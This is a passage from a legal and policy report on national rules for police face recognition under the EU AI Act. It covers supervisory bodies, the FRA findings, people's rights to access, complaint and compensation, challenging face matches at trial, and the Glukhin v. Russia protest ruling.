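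Legislating on searches of recordings first lets parliament see how the police use the software before it decides on live searches. But by then the police may already have the software, trained staff and a reference database, so the second bill may look like a small technical step.

Under recital 40 of the AI Act, a protocol to the EU treaties exempts Ireland from the rules on live and recorded police identification wherever it has not joined the EU's underlying rules on police and criminal justice cooperation. Under recital 41, Denmark is exempt from the same rules. These exemptions do not by themselves authorise live face recognition, because both countries' data protection laws and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. But an Irish or Danish defendant may not be able to rely on Article 5, so the wording of national law matters more in these two countries than elsewhere in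 the EU.

Sweden has drawn up a separate law on live face recognition by police, mainly in response to shootings and bombings by criminal gangs. The law follows the purposes in Article 5, so the Swedish dispute is more about whether police should have the power than whether EU law permits it.

The Act's list of offences still limits how much such a law can help with gang crime. Murder and weapons trafficking are on the list, but simply possessing a gun is not. Police could search live for a known gunman after a killing, but not for a teenager carrying a gun for somebody else, unless they could connect the teenager to trafficking or membership of a criminal organisation.

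### Where the laws go beyond Article 5

A national law can exceed the limits in Article 5 through its purposes, its approval procedure or its definition of live use. The purposes Italy allows are mostly within the limits, and the dispute is about who approves preventive searches. Hungary allows searches for offences far outside the limits, so it can defend this only by arguing that the searches are not live. In Saxony the purpose may be acceptable, but there is no suitable law.

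The draft Italian wording allowed live searches for people who are "identifiable" in relation to a threat, while Article 5(2) of the AI Act refers to a "specifically targeted individual". The two terms can both describe an attacker whose picture police have but whose name they do not know, but they differ if police load the faces of everyone who belongs to a radical group and wait to see who turns up at a march. An Italian prosecutor can prevent that by requiring a separate reason for each person on the list.

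| State | Permitted purposes | Who authorises | Where | Possible breach of Article 5 | State's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Threats, missing people, victims, Annex II suspects | Prosecutor for prevention; judge for suspects | Public places, in a defined area; no documented live search | Prosecutor may not be independent enough | Prosecutors are independent magistrates |
| Hungary | Recorded searches for any offence, including petty ones | No judge | Nationwide | Banned if results arrive while people are still there | Comparison takes place afterwards |
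| Germany, Hesse | Missing people, victims, terrorist threats | Judge | Frankfurt station district, since July 2025 | Permanent scanning may exceed strict necessity | Each search has a named target and a judge's approval |
| Germany, Saxony's system | Suspects in serious investigations | Prosecutor or court under general rules | Görlitz area; lent to Berlin and others | No specific law; delay of only seconds | General surveillance powers are enough |
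| Ireland | Recorded searches in the first bill; live use in the second | Senior officer for recordings | No live system under the first bill | Article 5 may not fully apply | Treaty protocol |
| Sweden | The purposes in Article 5 | Prior approval, as the Act requires | Public places | None obvious in its purposes | Law follows the Act |
| Czech Republic | None | Nobody | Prague airport, until August 2025 | No national law | Police switched the system off |

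## Supervising police use and challenging a match

Even a good law needs someone to check that police follow it. Supervisors in the EU have considerable powers over police face searches, but they see few individual searches, and the people whose faces police compare seldom find out.

### What the EU's rights agency found

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published its study *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes* on 30 September 2026. The project began in January 2023 and combined legal analysis with interviews, observation of police at work and a public survey.

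The original plan, in FRA's *Record of Processing Activity* (2024), named France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands. The published report covers seven countries, according to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*. Under the plan, researchers would interview police, technology suppliers, data protection authorities, human rights institutions, campaign groups and affected people, mostly in person, and anonymise the answers. They would also observe officers at work without taking part.

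Observation is the most valuable of these methods, because official statistics do not show how examiners treat a candidate list. But police forces that let researchers observe them may be more careful than others.

The survey plan was for 300 interviews at six public places in two countries where police use the technology. Even a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, and a random sample of 50 people at one place would have a margin of about 14 points. Passers-by near police cameras are also not a random sample of a country's population. The survey can show how people react in such places, but it is weak evidence of what Europeans in general think.

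FRA accepts that the technology can support public security and protect people from crime, and finds that a growing number of member states use or are considering it. It recommends that police have a comprehensive legal basis with defined purposes, independent oversight, fundamental rights impact assessments, and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies or political gatherings before they start using it. The recommendation on assemblies goes beyond the AI Act, which has no special rule for demonstrations.

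On 9 October the agency published a second report, on how all member states apply the Law Enforcement Directive. It found problems with understanding and following the rules, with the role and resources of data protection officers, and with supervision. Police, prosecutors and data protection authorities need clearer guidance, training and more resources, according to FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026).

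The shortage of resources severely limits checks on face searches. At one hour per search, checking all 313,500 searches that Germany's criminal police made in 2025 would occupy about 200 people for a year. One person could check a random sample of 400 in about ten weeks, which would be enough to estimate the share of unjustified searches to within about five percentage points. A small authority could manage that if police had recorded a reason for each search.

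### Who checks what

| Body | What it checks | What it can do | Can it fine the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising judge or authority | Requests for live searches, and from December 2027 some recorded ones | Refuse, which obliges police to stop and delete | No |
| Police data protection officer | Compliance inside the force | Advise and monitor | No |
| Data protection authority | Police use of personal data | Depends on the state, from a formal objection to a ban | In some states |
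| Market surveillance authority | Compliance with the AI Act | Demand documents, require corrections, restrict or withdraw a system | Each state decides |
| European Commission | A state's laws and general practice | Take the state to the Court of Justice | No, but the Court can impose payments on the state |

The judge sees the request that police write, usually with nobody there to argue against it. After approving a search, the judge does not normally learn how many false alerts it produced.

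The data protection officer works for the force and can see its records every day. Under Articles 32 to 34 of the Directive, the force must involve the officer in good time and provide the necessary resources, but it can reject the officer's advice. If the force ignored a warning from the officer, a lawyer who obtains that warning has strong evidence that the force knew of the problem.

Data protection authorities can demand access to the data police process and any information needed for an inspection. Article 25 requires police systems to log who consulted data, when and why, and the authorities can ask for those logs. Some systems built before May 2016 had until May 2026 to comply, so records of older searches may be poor. The authorities do not supervise courts acting in their judicial role, and states may also exempt other independent judicial bodies. An authority may therefore be able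 to examine how officers ran a live search but not the judge's decision to allow it.

Article 47 of the Directive requires states to give their supervisory authorities effective powers to correct breaches, such as orders to erase data and bans on processing. Germany's federal commissioner can often only object formally. The commissioner can order measures against the BKA, which runs GES, but only for a significant breach and after an objection. Regulators elsewhere can do more. France's CNIL, for example, ordered the interior ministry to block face recognition in its video software.

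The Directive leaves penalties to the member states. The Swedish regulator could fine the police for using Clearview, but the Finnish regulator could not, and the Austrian, German and French regulators cannot fine a state police force. A fine reduces the budget of the force that broke the law and attracts attention, although one argument against fines is that they only move public money from one account to another. An order to stop searching probably worries a police chief more than a fine.

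For police biometrics, Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority can examine the supplier's technical documents and, if other checks are not enough, the source code. This could help answer questions that Fraunhofer IGD and the Südkreuz trial left open because manufacturers kept their algorithms secret. Until December 2027, the authority's work on police searches mainly concerns the Act's bans. The fine for breaking a ban can be up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but Article 99(8) lets each state decide whether its public bodies can be fined.

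The European Commission can bring proceedings against a state whose law or practice breaches EU law, but it does not decide individual complaints about a match. It first sends the state a letter, then a formal opinion, and can finally take the case to the Court of Justice. In February 2021 the Court ordered Spain to pay €15 million, plus €89,000 for each further day of delay, because it had not written the Law Enforcement Directive into national law. Anyone can send the Commission a complaint, but it does not have to sue.

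### Finding out that police made a search

If a woman questioned about a burglary suspects that police found her through face recognition, the case file may mention it. More often she has to ask, because the Directive contains no clear duty to tell people about each search. Article 13 requires police to publish general information and to give individuals more "in specific cases", but police may delay or withhold this additional information to protect an investigation. FRA warned in 2019 that people who do not know about a face scan cannot challenge its misuse.

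Section 101 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure lists the covert measures that authorities must disclose afterwards. The list does not include Section 98c, the legal basis police use for GES searches.

The Court of Justice has moved towards requiring police to tell people when they have accessed their data. In C-548/21, decided in October 2024, Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone after customs found cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. He learned of the attempts only when an officer testified in court. The Court held that the authorities must tell the person why they were allowed access to the phone, as soon as this can no longer harm the investigation. A defence lawyer can argue that the same duty applies when police identify someone by face, although a face search reveals less than a phone search.

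It is harder to say what police should tell candidates whom examiners reject. In the BKA's test, each product returned 100 candidates per search. If GES did the same in each of the criminal police's 313,500 searches in 2025, the average person on file would have appeared on five or six candidate lists. Notifying everyone each time would be impractical and alarm people for little benefit. Police could instead record every list, tell people about the lists that led to inquiries, and disclose the rest on request.

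#### The access request

Article 14 of the Directive gives everyone the right to ask a police force whether it processes their data and, if so, to see the data and learn the purpose, legal basis, origin, recipients and storage period. Police must answer without undue delay and normally free of charge. A vague request tends to get a vague answer, so the woman should ask whether the force:

- holds photographs or face templates of her, why it holds them, and when it last reviewed them;
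- has run a search with a picture of her, or one that put her on a candidate list;
- recorded the date, reason, software, score and examiners' conclusions;
- passed any of this to another authority.

If the photograph and the search belong to different agencies, she should write to both. Someone who fears that police followed them as an unnamed figure may have to supply a recent picture, a time and a place so that police can find the right footage. Once a match is part of a criminal file, Article 18 lets states apply the access rules of criminal procedure instead. Her lawyer should then ask to inspect the file.

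Police can refuse access to data under Article 15 to protect an investigation, public or national security, or other people's rights. They must normally give reasons, but may leave them out if the reasons would reveal what they are withholding. They can therefore respond without confirming or denying that they ran a search.

#### Asking through the authority

When police refuse, Article 17 lets a person ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. The authority must at least tell the person that it made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. In France, someone who wants to see their record in the TAJ writes to the interior ministry first, and can turn to CNIL after a refusal or two months without an answer.

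In 2016 the Belgian authorities refused a man the security clearance he needed for a job because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data for access to his police data, and it replied only that it had made the necessary checks. In November 2023 the Court of Justice held (C-333/22) that such a reply is a binding decision, which a court must be able to review. The reviewing court must be able to see the grounds and evidence even if the man cannot, so he may still not learn what police hold on him.

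### Complaint, court and compensation

The cheapest option is to complain to the data protection authority, as N. did with help from epicenter.works after the Vienna protest search. Under Article 55 of the Directive, a person can ask a non-profit group to complain or sue on their behalf. Under Article 54, the person can also sue the police without complaining first. If the authority ignores a complaint or gives no update within three months, the person can go to court.

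| Step | Time limit | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | None for asking; police answer "without undue delay" | Police withhold the answer or have deleted the record |
| Complaint to the authority | National law; in Austria one year from learning of the search and three years from the search | The person learns too late |
| Court action over the authority's silence | Possible after three months | The authority sends a progress report but no decision |
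| Challenge to the authority's decision | National law; four weeks in Austria | The court gives the authority's view great weight |
| Claim for compensation | National limitation period | The person cannot prove harm |
| European Court of Human Rights | Four months from the final national decision | The person has not used every national remedy |

The Austrian three-year limit punishes people for the secrecy of the search. A fairer rule would start the period when police tell the person.

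A person may also sue over live cameras without having been matched. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026) sets out a claim of this kind against Frankfurt's live system. The claimants argue that the scanning violates their right to control their own data. They sit on the board of an advice centre and say that the cameras frighten off clients and endanger its work. On EU law, they argue that Hesse's police act lacks sufficiently detailed rules on human oversight and reporting, and that its emergency power does not meet the requirements of the AI Act.

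In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that a number plate check affects drivers even when there is no match, which helps the claimants. If their claim succeeded, passers-by would not have to prove that a camera scanned them on a particular day, which is impossible. It would not help people whose records the police search in a stored database, who may live hundreds of kilometres from the crime.

#### Erasure and money

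Someone who wants an old photograph removed from a police database should request access to their data before asking for erasure, because deletion may also remove evidence of any search that used the photograph. If the data could matter in court, the person can ask police to restrict their use instead. When police erase or correct data, Article 16 requires them to tell the authorities that received the data, which must then erase or correct their own copies. This duty will matter more when police search each other's face databases through Prüm II. Erasure does not remove the person's name from an investigation that has already started.

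Article 56 of the Directive entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for non-financial harm such as distress. In GDPR cases, the Court of Justice has held that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a breach alone does not prove harm. The same reasoning probably applies to the Directive. Someone who only appeared far down a list of candidate matches would find harm much harder to prove than someone who spent a night in a cell.

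Compensation can be small. In March 2024 the Court ordered Europol to pay €2,000 to a Slovak businessman after intimate messages from his phones reached the press (C-755/21 P). Few people will risk a lawsuit for that amount, so most claims will depend on campaign groups or legal insurance.

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees compensation for an unlawful arrest, but arresting an innocent person can be lawful if police had reasonable grounds for suspicion. National law may still provide compensation for the time in custody. In a case like that of David P., a lawyer would examine both the arrest warrant and the face search behind it.

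INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, wants police to state what remedy misidentified people will have before using face recognition. It counts a person as misidentified when a reviewer wrongly picks them from a candidate list and police then act against them, for example by questioning them. Under that definition, David P. was misidentified, although the Austrian ministry reported no false matches.

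### Challenging the match at trial

A face match rarely appears at trial as the main evidence. Police use it to find a name, then present a witness who recognised the defendant, evidence from a search of the flat or a confession. The defence therefore has to ask how police first came across the defendant. If they used a face search, the lawyer needs the original image and any edited version, the full candidate list with scores, the threshold, the software version and both examiners' notes.

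These records can change how strong the case looks. If the defendant ranked 14th and the examiners rejected the 13 people who scored higher, the court should hear why. As in the case of David P., a witness who identified the defendant after the match adds little, and an alibi or a phone's location deserves more weight.

Directive 2012/13/EU gives defendants access to the material evidence that the authorities hold, but national courts decide most disputes about what that evidence includes. Prosecutors may object that an intermediate list of candidates is not evidence, or that the software is a trade secret.

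National law also decides whether a court may use evidence from an unlawful search. The European Court of Human Rights does not treat a trial as unfair merely because police obtained evidence in breach of the right to private life. It considers the trial as a whole, including whether the defendant could contest the evidence and how reliable it was. Evidence from a search may therefore help convict the defendant even if a court rules that the search was unlawful.

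In cases about phone and internet data that states kept unlawfully, the Court of Justice ruled that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a technical field unknown to the judges, and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. A match score from secret software could meet all three conditions. A match that only gave police a lead probably would not, because the court would rely on the evidence police gathered afterwards.

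### Protests and *Glukhin v. Russia*

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison, and a banner about the case. He was alone and disturbed nobody. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him, collected metro footage and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

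Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights still accepted his account, because Russia did not deny it and gave no other explanation for how police had identified him so quickly. The ruling helps others in his position, since a state that keeps no records cannot count on winning for lack of proof.

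The judges found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression. They doubted that Russian law was adequate, because it allowed biometric processing "in connection with the administration of justice" without limiting the situations, purposes or people concerned. They held that the searches were unnecessary in any case, because Glukhin's offence was minor and he had endangered nobody. They said using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". The Court awarded him €9,800 in damages.

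The judgment formally binds only Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in 2022. But all EU states are parties to the Convention and can expect the Court to apply the same reasoning to them. The EU Charter must also protect rights at least as strongly as the Convention where the two correspond, so judges applying the Law Enforcement Directive have to take the case into account. Hungary's power to search for people at banned Pride marches is especially open to challenge, because it too concerns a minor offence at a peaceful protest.

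The ruling does not outlaw all use of face recognition at demonstrations. The Court accepted that modern techniques help fight crime, and it did not have to decide what police may do when protesters throw petrol bombs.

#### The police case at violent demonstrations

After the G20 riots, in which people were hurt, Hamburg police had more video than officers could watch. The right to peaceful assembly does not protect somebody who throws a bottle at a person's head, and police can argue that identifying attackers later from recordings protects peaceful demonstrators as well as shopkeepers and officers. Police then don't have to charge into a crowd or surround hundreds of people to catch a few, and masked attackers who move from city to city are otherwise hard to trace.

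Some defenders of these searches liken them to fingerprinting because police analyse the material after the event, but human rights advocates reject that comparison in TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*. A fingerprint at a burgled house usually comes from someone who touched something there, whereas footage of a march shows everyone who came. Peaceful protesters also keep their right to protest when people near them turn violent.

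The police argument justifies searching for the bottle thrower, but not for everyone else. Suppose 5,000 people march and 20 of them attack officers. At one false match per million comparisons, searching the German database for the 20 attackers would return about 150 false candidates for examiners to reject. Searching for all 5,000 marchers would return about 37,500, and the correct matches would give police a list of people who had attended a lawful protest.

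FRA's proposed limits on identifying participants in peaceful gatherings address this danger. A law could apply them by allowing a search only for a person whom the footage shows committing a listed violent offence, with a judge's approval and a written reason for each face. Police would have to crop out bystanders before the comparison, delete the other footage by a fixed date and tell the person about the search once doing so could no longer harm the case. Officers would lose some leads, especially where an attacker hid behind others and the camera caught only his companions. They could still question witnesses and look for those companions by ordinary means, without running face searches on people because they attended a protest.
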